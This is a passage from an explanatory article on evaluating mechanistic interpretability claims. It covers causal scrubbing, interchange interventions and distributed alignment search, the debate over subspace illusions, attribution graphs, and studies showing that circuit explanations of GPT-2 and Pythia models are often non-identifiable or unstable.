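Besides listing the parts of a circuit, an explanation usually includes claims about what information each part carries. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) devised causal scrubbing to test such claims. If only one property of the input matters at some point in the network, replacing the activation there with one from any other input that shares the property should leave the output about the same.

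One testable claim is that the only information the S-Inhibition Heads pass to the Name Mover Heads is whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

1. Write the explanation as a small graph that states which parts matter and which property of the sentence each one carries.
2. Choose a sentence, for example one in which the repeated name came second.
3. For each part that supposedly matters, pick a random sentence that shares the relevant property and use the part's activation on that sentence. For the S-Inhibition Heads, any sentence whose repeated name came second will do, whatever the names are.
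4. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation on a completely random sentence.
5. Apply the same rule to everything that feeds into the replaced parts, back to the start of the network.
6. Repeat this for many sentences and compare the average performance with that of the intact network and with a baseline whose output is unrelated to the input.

A common summary is the share of performance that survives:

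$$\frac{\text{scrubbed} - \text{baseline}}{\text{intact} - \text{baseline}}$$

Testing the claim in the example by scrubbing should reduce the model's performance somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads also pass on which name is repeated, although the name's position matters more. Scrubbing would mix up the names and destroy that information.

A high score is impressive only if the explanation permits many replacements. If someone claims that every part of the model depends on the entire sentence, the only permitted replacement is the same sentence, and the explanation scores 100% without explaining anything. Averages can also hide errors, because replacements that help on some sentences can cancel out replacements that hurt on others.

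### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing mostly checks that the network behaves the same after changes that shouldn't matter, while an interchange intervention checks that a change that should matter has the predicted effect. An interchange intervention compares the network with a simple algorithm that contains an intermediate variable. For IOI, the variable could be whether the repeated name came first or second, and the algorithm outputs the name in the other position.

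The researcher takes a base sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a source sentence in which the repeated name is the first of the two names. In the base sentence, the repeated name is the second, so the algorithm outputs the first, "Mary". If the researcher replaces the variable's value with its value from the source sentence, the algorithm outputs "John". The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network by running it on the base sentence with the relevant activation from the source sentence. If the network also outputs "John", it matches the algorithm on this swap.

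Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of $n$ such pairs that match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b_i;\, h \leftarrow h(s_i)) = \text{algorithm}(b_i;\, z \leftarrow z(s_i))\,\big]$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs, $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the variable. If the match is perfect for every permitted intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice researchers test only a sample of swaps, so Wu and colleagues describe 100% accuracy as faithfulness under the interventions performed. The test is hard to pass by chance because "John" is the wrong answer to the base sentence, and random damage to the network is unlikely to consistently produce the particular wrong answer that the algorithm predicts.

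A variable may not have a neuron or a head to itself, though. Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find variables spread over many neurons. In the one-dimensional case, it looks for a direction $v$ of length 1 and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's. The network's weights don't change. The researcher then tests the direction on new pairs.

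Wu and colleagues used DAS to trace the name-position variable through GPT-2 small. Swapping one direction in the residual stream gave an accuracy of about 11% just before layer 8 and about 69% just after it. The output of the layer's attention heads alone gave 48%, but no single head scored above 0%. The two heads that Wang and colleagues had credited in this layer were the two whose omission reduced accuracy most, but together they scored less than 20%. The variable seems to be spread over more heads than the published circuit suggests.

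### The subspace illusion

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions where intervening makes the network behave as the algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can create a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use.

Two dimensions are enough to show how. Suppose that an activation is $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a feature of the input and is always −1 or 1. Later layers ignore $x$, and the network's output is simply $y$, which is always 0. The feature therefore has no effect on the output. Now patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input with $x = 1$ into one with $x = -1$. The two activations have projections $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ on $v$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the new activation is

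$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The output has changed from 0 to 1, although the network never used the feature. The result makes it look as though the researcher has found where the network stores the feature and changed its value.

The direction $v$ combines two directions that have no effect when patched separately. Makelov and colleagues call $(1, 0)$ disconnected because activations vary along it but later layers don't use it. They call $(0, 1)$ dormant because changing the activation along it would change the output, but no input does this. Patching along $v$ uses the variation in $x$ to push $y$ to a value it never normally takes. Patching the whole activation would reveal the problem, because it would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output at 0.

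The same thing can happen in MLP layers, which have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, are lost. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-position variable in the MLP of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name.

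| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

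A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's confidence in the right answer, yet patching one direction within the layer removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects where the Name Mover Heads attend was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

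No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, because at least one later head reads from each direction. The team therefore counted a direction there as disconnected if it does not affect where the three Name Mover Heads attend. This makes the comparison between the two locations a little uneven.

Makelov and colleagues think the illusion may also explain why ROME can edit facts in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate them. They found that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP layer. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

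### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the people behind DAS, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the check for a disconnected part can also wrongly reject genuine directions. Their example is a toy network from the original article. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the genuine carrier of the input. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5, as it should.

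Wu and colleagues split this direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, into a part that the output ignores and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8, a fifth of the full change. By that standard, this obviously genuine direction would count as an illusion.

However, this calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1, while the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length changes the hidden values to $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output to $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this case rescaling removes the discrepancy. The supposedly illusory direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also passes the check after rescaling, because the output is one number and only one direction can affect it. The toy network therefore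 doesn't show that the check rejects genuine directions, but the check can't distinguish a genuine direction from an illusory one in this network.

The broader argument is geometric and doesn't depend on that example. Inputs determine the directions along which activations vary, and those directions can overlap with ones that later layers ignore. A real variable will often lie partly along ignored directions, so ordinary patches will move activations along them too. Wu and colleagues regard a dormant route as a fact about the network that a good method should discover. They also point out that the toy network can be read as computing $x - x + x$, so that it copies its input in two ways and both descriptions are legitimate. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden values swaps the roles of the directions. But they argue that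 in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the measurements. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, whereas their own studies routinely find much higher accuracies, such as about 85% for the Alpaca model. They interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate a trivial change, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. The warning is fair, but it matters less here because GPT-2 small starts with a logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% reduces the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

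Their criticism of a separate experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a new direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Success therefore shows only that some direction makes the model give the other answer, and almost any model would have such a direction.

The two groups largely agree on the numbers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they found accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues have shown that a patch along one direction can change the output even when the layer as a whole doesn't normally carry the information there. Their strongest evidence is that patching the whole layer moved the answer the wrong way, and Wu and colleagues don't account for this result in their reply. Wu and colleagues have shown that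 a direction can have a disconnected part without being illusory, and that a stricter measure would have rejected the MLP result anyway.

Whether the MLP direction is an illusion depends on what is claimed about it. Changing this direction does shift the model towards the other name, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the model uses it to keep track of the names.

### Almost any algorithm can fit

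DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. Networks may store some information in more complicated ways, which more flexible maps between the network and the algorithm could capture. To use such a map, researchers transform the activation with any invertible function, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and transform it back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if the map's complexity is unlimited.

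Two of the theorem's assumptions explain most of the result. Every input must produce a different activation in each layer, and each layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. Under the first assumption, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation and look up what the algorithm would do with it. Under the second, the map can turn the swapped coordinates into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the match gives no information about how the network does the task. The theorem also assumes that the inputs can be listed, that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

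The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm, a version of IOI, checks which name is repeated and outputs the other. The maps aligned this algorithm with randomly weighted networks of every size with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, even though those models can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

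In practice, not every algorithm fit. On a simpler task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that copies the first vector as its first step scored only about 50% with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were still not flexible enough.

A good match is more informative when only linear maps are allowed, as is normal in DAS. For the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find a preference for linear maps intuitively appealing but say they can't formally justify it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so they may also learn part of the solution. And a linear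 map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly.

Testing on new inputs also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy on IOI was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. Researchers can also report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex, and repeat the search on random networks as a null control.

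An intervention can mislead even when it uses a linear map and is tested on new inputs. The direction in the layer 8 MLP was linear, and Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Those tests guard against a map that has memorised its training examples, but patching the whole layer showed that this direction opened a route the model doesn't normally use. A null control would also have exposed the problem, because the team found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

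### Attribution graphs

Researchers use attribution graphs to generate a candidate explanation from a network's response to one prompt, rather than to test an explanation they already have. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced the method in 2025. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

The graph describes a substitute for the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains how to build one. Researchers replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a model trained to imitate the layer's output using a small number of active features. Because the imitation is imperfect, they add an error term equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling of the residual stream at their values on the prompt. The resulting local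 replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms differ for every input.

With those parts frozen, every remaining influence is linear. The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines it, is a product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,\big(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t\big)$$

Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads from, and $J$ describes how the frozen network carries a signal from $s$ to $t$. These arrows form the graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

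Evidence for the graph comes from interventions on the original model, not from matching its output, which the error terms guarantee. Researchers change the activity of a group of features, then check whether later features and the output change as the arrows predict. For the sum 36 + 59, Anthropic's researchers found one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the features for the last digit weakened, while those for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results therefore support the separate paths better than any exact account of how the model computes the digits.

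These tests share some of the graph's assumptions. Anthropic's researchers kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, as in the graph. If a feature works by changing where a head attends, the graph omits that effect and the test can't detect the omission. For some interventions, they chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output, which makes an effect easier to see but exaggerates its typical size.

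The method also often fails to produce a usable explanation. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website that summarises AI research, it yields satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. Published examples presumably come mostly from that 25%, so readers see few of the prompts where the graph was unintelligible. A satisfying explanation can also be wrong, so fewer than 25% of graphs may be both understandable and correct.

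*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) later measured how much the graphs leave out, comparing four transcoder designs on 100 prompts using two standard scores. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels entirely through features and avoids the error terms. The best design scored 0.617, so about 38% of the influence still passed through error terms. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each important node comes from features or words, and the best design scored 0.902. The replacement score is much lower because an influence can pass through several nodes on its way to the output and may meet an error term at each step. This completeness score doesn't measure what Wang and colleagues meant by completeness, because it involves no ablations. Neither score shows that the original model uses these features.

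Researchers can hold an explanation to a higher standard than a plausible graph by deciding in advance what would count against it. For example, a model may seem to show *latent planning* by choosing a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for such a claim. The model must represent the rhyming word before producing it, and that representation must causally affect whether the word appears. A feature for "rabbit" that is active early in the line would meet the first condition, but if suppressing it left the rhyme unchanged, the planning claim would fail.

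## Would another analyst find the same mechanism?

An explanation can outperform a null control and hold up under interventions while a different explanation does just as well. Two researchers could then publish incompatible accounts of the same behaviour in the same network without either making a mistake. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would settle the values of its parameters. Some interpretability researchers now ask whether enough evidence would likewise single out one explanation.

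### What identifiability requires

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes any attempt to explain a network by three choices. The researcher decides which questions the explanation should answer, such as what the network outputs when a certain head is ablated. They also decide which explanations to allow (all circuits of attention heads, say) and how to measure the error of an answer. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $D$ the error measure, the total error of an explanation $e$ is

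$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest possible error, apart from harmless relabelling such as swapping the names of 0 and 1. If two explanations tie for the lowest error, collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of that error but doesn't distinguish between them.

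Two explanations can fit the evidence equally well for either of two reasons. The first is underspecification, which means that the allowed explanations are too varied to be told apart using the available evidence. Suppose that two neurons have identical activations on every review in a dataset, and that these activations track whether the review is positive. Probes that read the first neuron, the second, or their average will be equally accurate. They would disagree only on texts where the neurons differ, and the dataset contains none. Underspecification mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations.

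Overdetermination occurs when the network itself has several routes that are each enough to produce the same output, as in the imaginary model with two identical circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two parts $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. There are four possible circuits, and testing one means setting everything outside it to 0.

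| Circuit | Matches the network on ordinary inputs | Output when $X = 0$ and $A$ is forced to 1 | Output when $X = 0$ and $B$ is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | No | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, and no general preference can decide between them because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. If we force each part to 1, only the circuit with both parts still matches the network. Adding tests can rule out explanations that fit exactly but can never create new ones, so richer interventions are the natural remedy for overdetermination.

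### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can list every possible circuit in a small enough network, but not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then searched it using the two strategies common in the field.

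One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The team ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The team tried only two algorithms and required perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms fit, with a combined total of 159 different valid placements in the network.

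Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Networks that have to use their neurons more efficiently may therefore have fewer rival explanations.

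These counts overstate the disagreement, though, because some of the explanations hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit, and two of them differ only in the output neuron, which is "not $P$" in one and "$Q$ and not $P$" in the other, where $P$ and $Q$ are the values of the neurons that feed it. In this circuit $Q$ is always 1 when $P$ is 0, so the two gates give the same output on every input. Two of the four algorithms that fit the same network assign the same quantities to the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped, which is harmless relabelling. Other explanations differ in substance, for instance about which of two neurons holds an intermediate value.

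It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The team also studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why, which is fair but isn't evidence that the problem persists.

### Rerunning the analysis

In language models, researchers can repeat an analysis with small changes and check whether they get the same circuit. They usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either:

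$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three tasks, including IOI, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They began with single connections in GPT-2 small. Even when they calculated a connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across sentences was about half its average. With the faster gradient-based estimates that most researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

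The team then made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, so that some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the full circuit search on each. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. When the team generated new examples or paraphrased the prompts instead, the average index was about 0.8.

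Changing the search settings had a larger effect. For the task of completing a span of years with a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs, but they shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The team found similarly low overlaps for IOI, but those are less informative. The IOI circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, and circuits that match the model this poorly can differ from each other in many ways.

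Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Circuits may vary because several fit equally well or because the estimates are noisy, and more data would reduce only the noise. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Even a perfectly stable circuit might not be unique, because a method that always breaks ties the same way will return the same circuit every time.

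### Scores that depend on the ablation

Even when two analysts agree on a circuit, they may disagree about how good it is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the IOI circuit, which originally scored 87%, using other reasonable methods. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Ablating at every token position tended to lower it, as did replacing activations with values from a single other sentence instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

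Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives a score of

$$\frac{(3+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = 100\%$$

Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives a score of (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit's score varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

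Some of these disagreements arise because analysts ask different questions about the same network. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. An analyst who sets that connection to zero destroys the information and would conclude that the connection belongs in the circuit, while one who replaces its value with the value from another text changes nothing and would conclude that it doesn't.

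Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this network to test three methods of finding circuits automatically. They took the circuit defined by zero ablation as the right answer, but the methods replaced activations with values from other texts instead of zeros, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

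The choice of ablation therefore helps define the question a researcher is asking. A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small output a name at all should use zero ablation, while mean ablation is better for studying what determines which name it outputs. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method.

### A preregistered grid of analyses

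Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks what this variation would mean for people who rely on an explanation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their systems' general logic, and a circuit could serve as evidence. But that evidence is of little use if a second analyst, using the same tool with equally defensible settings, would have submitted a contradictory description.

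Mahale took every setting from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Objective that guides the search | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Source of corrupted sentences | 4, for the five ablation methods that use them |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines circuit size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
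| Random seed | 5 |

This gives 18,480 combinations for GPT-2 small and the IOI task. A software error made one of the seven objectives crash, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 analyses produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about how many parts it involves and whether they are mainly in the early, middle or late layers. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give statement $c$, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements is

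$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, found in 41.1% of analyses, was that the behaviour is distributed over many parts and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on few parts and is mainly in the late layers. Mahale's most lenient standard for official use would require 80% of analyses to agree on one statement.

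The circuits also differed greatly, with a median Jaccard index of 4%, but this median mostly reflects differences in size. The circuits contained anywhere from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard index of only 0.1%. Given the sizes that Mahale reports, about 47% of pairs could not have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

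Differences in circuit size also inflate the 73.2%, because the statements mention size. Among circuits of the same size, Mahale found that the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so discovered circuits do contain information about where the behaviour happens. But the 27% understates the disagreement, because circuits with 5,000 or more connections all produced the same statement. Without those circuits, Mahale's figures imply about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones.

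Agreeing on one setting would not be enough to make analysts' statements match. Using the same evaluation metric helped most, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs. The random seed made almost no difference.

The study is a single-author preprint that covers one model and one task. Its results also rely heavily on one of the four metrics, which accounts for 52% of the circuits because the other three rejected most candidates. Mahale preregistered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

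### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

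The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other results suggest that the models process rare and common tokens similarly. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the computation. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for this mismatch between different circuits and similar processing.

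A test that finds no difference is only informative if it would have found a real one. The team therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and the team's usual analysis detected the difference. On the copying task, the analysis could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The analysis also did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a single component.

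If Makou and colleagues are right, Mahale's contradictory statements could describe interchangeable circuits. Mahale tested this by checking which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences, counting both cases where they were both right and cases where they were both wrong. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

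Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 59.7% of sentences. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

That is true of the circuits as a group, but it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing between two names. Two circuits with accuracy that low will often disagree, whatever the model does. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and their kappa depends on whether they fail on the same few sentences.

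Another difference is that Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mainly changed the method. Running the transfer and swapping tests on only Mahale's accurate circuits would make the two studies easier to compare. Until someone does that, the better-supported conclusion is that a difference in structure is weak evidence for a difference in mechanism.

### How the comparison affects the verdict

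Whether two circuits count as similar also depends on whether we compare their heads or their connections. Suppose that in one circuit head $A$ sends information to head $C$ and $B$ sends it to $D$, while in another $A$ sends it to $D$ and $B$ sends it to $C$. The two circuits share no connections, even though they contain the same heads.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They then compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to that of a random baseline, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the top ten attention heads.

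Most of the higher overlap depended on a fixed rule for breaking ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the rule decided which of them made the top ten. When Sheng and Fu chose among tied heads at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.

For example, suppose two models have about a thousand heads each, and only two heads in each model score above zero, with none in common. If the rule fills the other eight places in each list with the lowest-numbered heads, the lists will normally share eight heads, for a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 67%. None of that overlap reflects what the models do. If the rule filled those places at random, the lists would usually share no heads.

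The same distinction between heads and connections affects faithfulness scores. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Sheng and Fu also ranked models by the relative size of their circuits, using models that had begun reinforcement learning from different starting points. The rankings were consistent across repeated extractions of the compact circuit. A claim that one model uses a larger circuit than another may therefore be reliable even when analysts can't agree on which connections belong in those circuits.

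### When several explanations fit

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer those that are simpler or have other explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. Such a preference either rules out some explanations or favors some from the start. This works well against underspecification, where a probe may fit the data only because it is flexible.

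Preferring small circuits works less well against overdetermination. In the example with $A$ and $B$, it leaves two candidates, and both are wrong because the network uses both $A$ and $B$. The simpler version of the IOI circuit also left out the backup heads. Simplicity did not single out one explanation of the XOR networks either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

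Richer interventions are more promising because they bring in new evidence. Forcing $A$ and $B$ to 1 settled the example, but there the researcher knew which parts to force. In a language model, a backup route may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. Even a demanding test can fail to distinguish between two explanations, as when both XOR algorithms had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

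If several explanations still fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. In the example, before the extra interventions, an analyst would report that either $A$ or $B$ is enough and that the evidence doesn't show which the network relies on. A list of 45,500 explanations would be useless, but an analyst could still report what they have in common. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most of the repeated searches, which would have given a small, effective core for their copying task.

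Realists about mechanisms would object that the network runs one particular algorithm, and that several explanations fit only because the tests are too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that even a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters on either view. The example with $A$ and $B$ supports the realist, since there was a right answer and a better test revealed it. The choice between "not $P$" and "$Q$ and not $P$" is harder because the two labels differ only when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which never happens in that circuit. A researcher could force both values to 0 and observe the output, but the result would describe a state that the network never enters by itself.

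Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. A pragmatist would treat explanations of networks the same way and ask only whether they serve a stated purpose. "$A$ only" predicts the output on ordinary inputs as well as "$A$ and $B$" does. But an engineer who relied on the shorter explanation to remove the behaviour would ablate only $A$, and the behaviour would remain.

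## Does the explanation predict behaviour it was not built on?

A researcher who already knows how a network behaves can keep adjusting an explanation until it fits. Predictions about inputs that weren't used to build the explanation are a better test because they are harder to get right. Wang and colleagues ran such a test by repeating both names in their IOI sentences, and found that their three-step procedure was incomplete. People who want to rely on an explanation also need it most for new inputs, because they can observe the network on the inputs they already have.

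### Simplified networks on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. They then assume that the simplified version works like the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by running simplified versions on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

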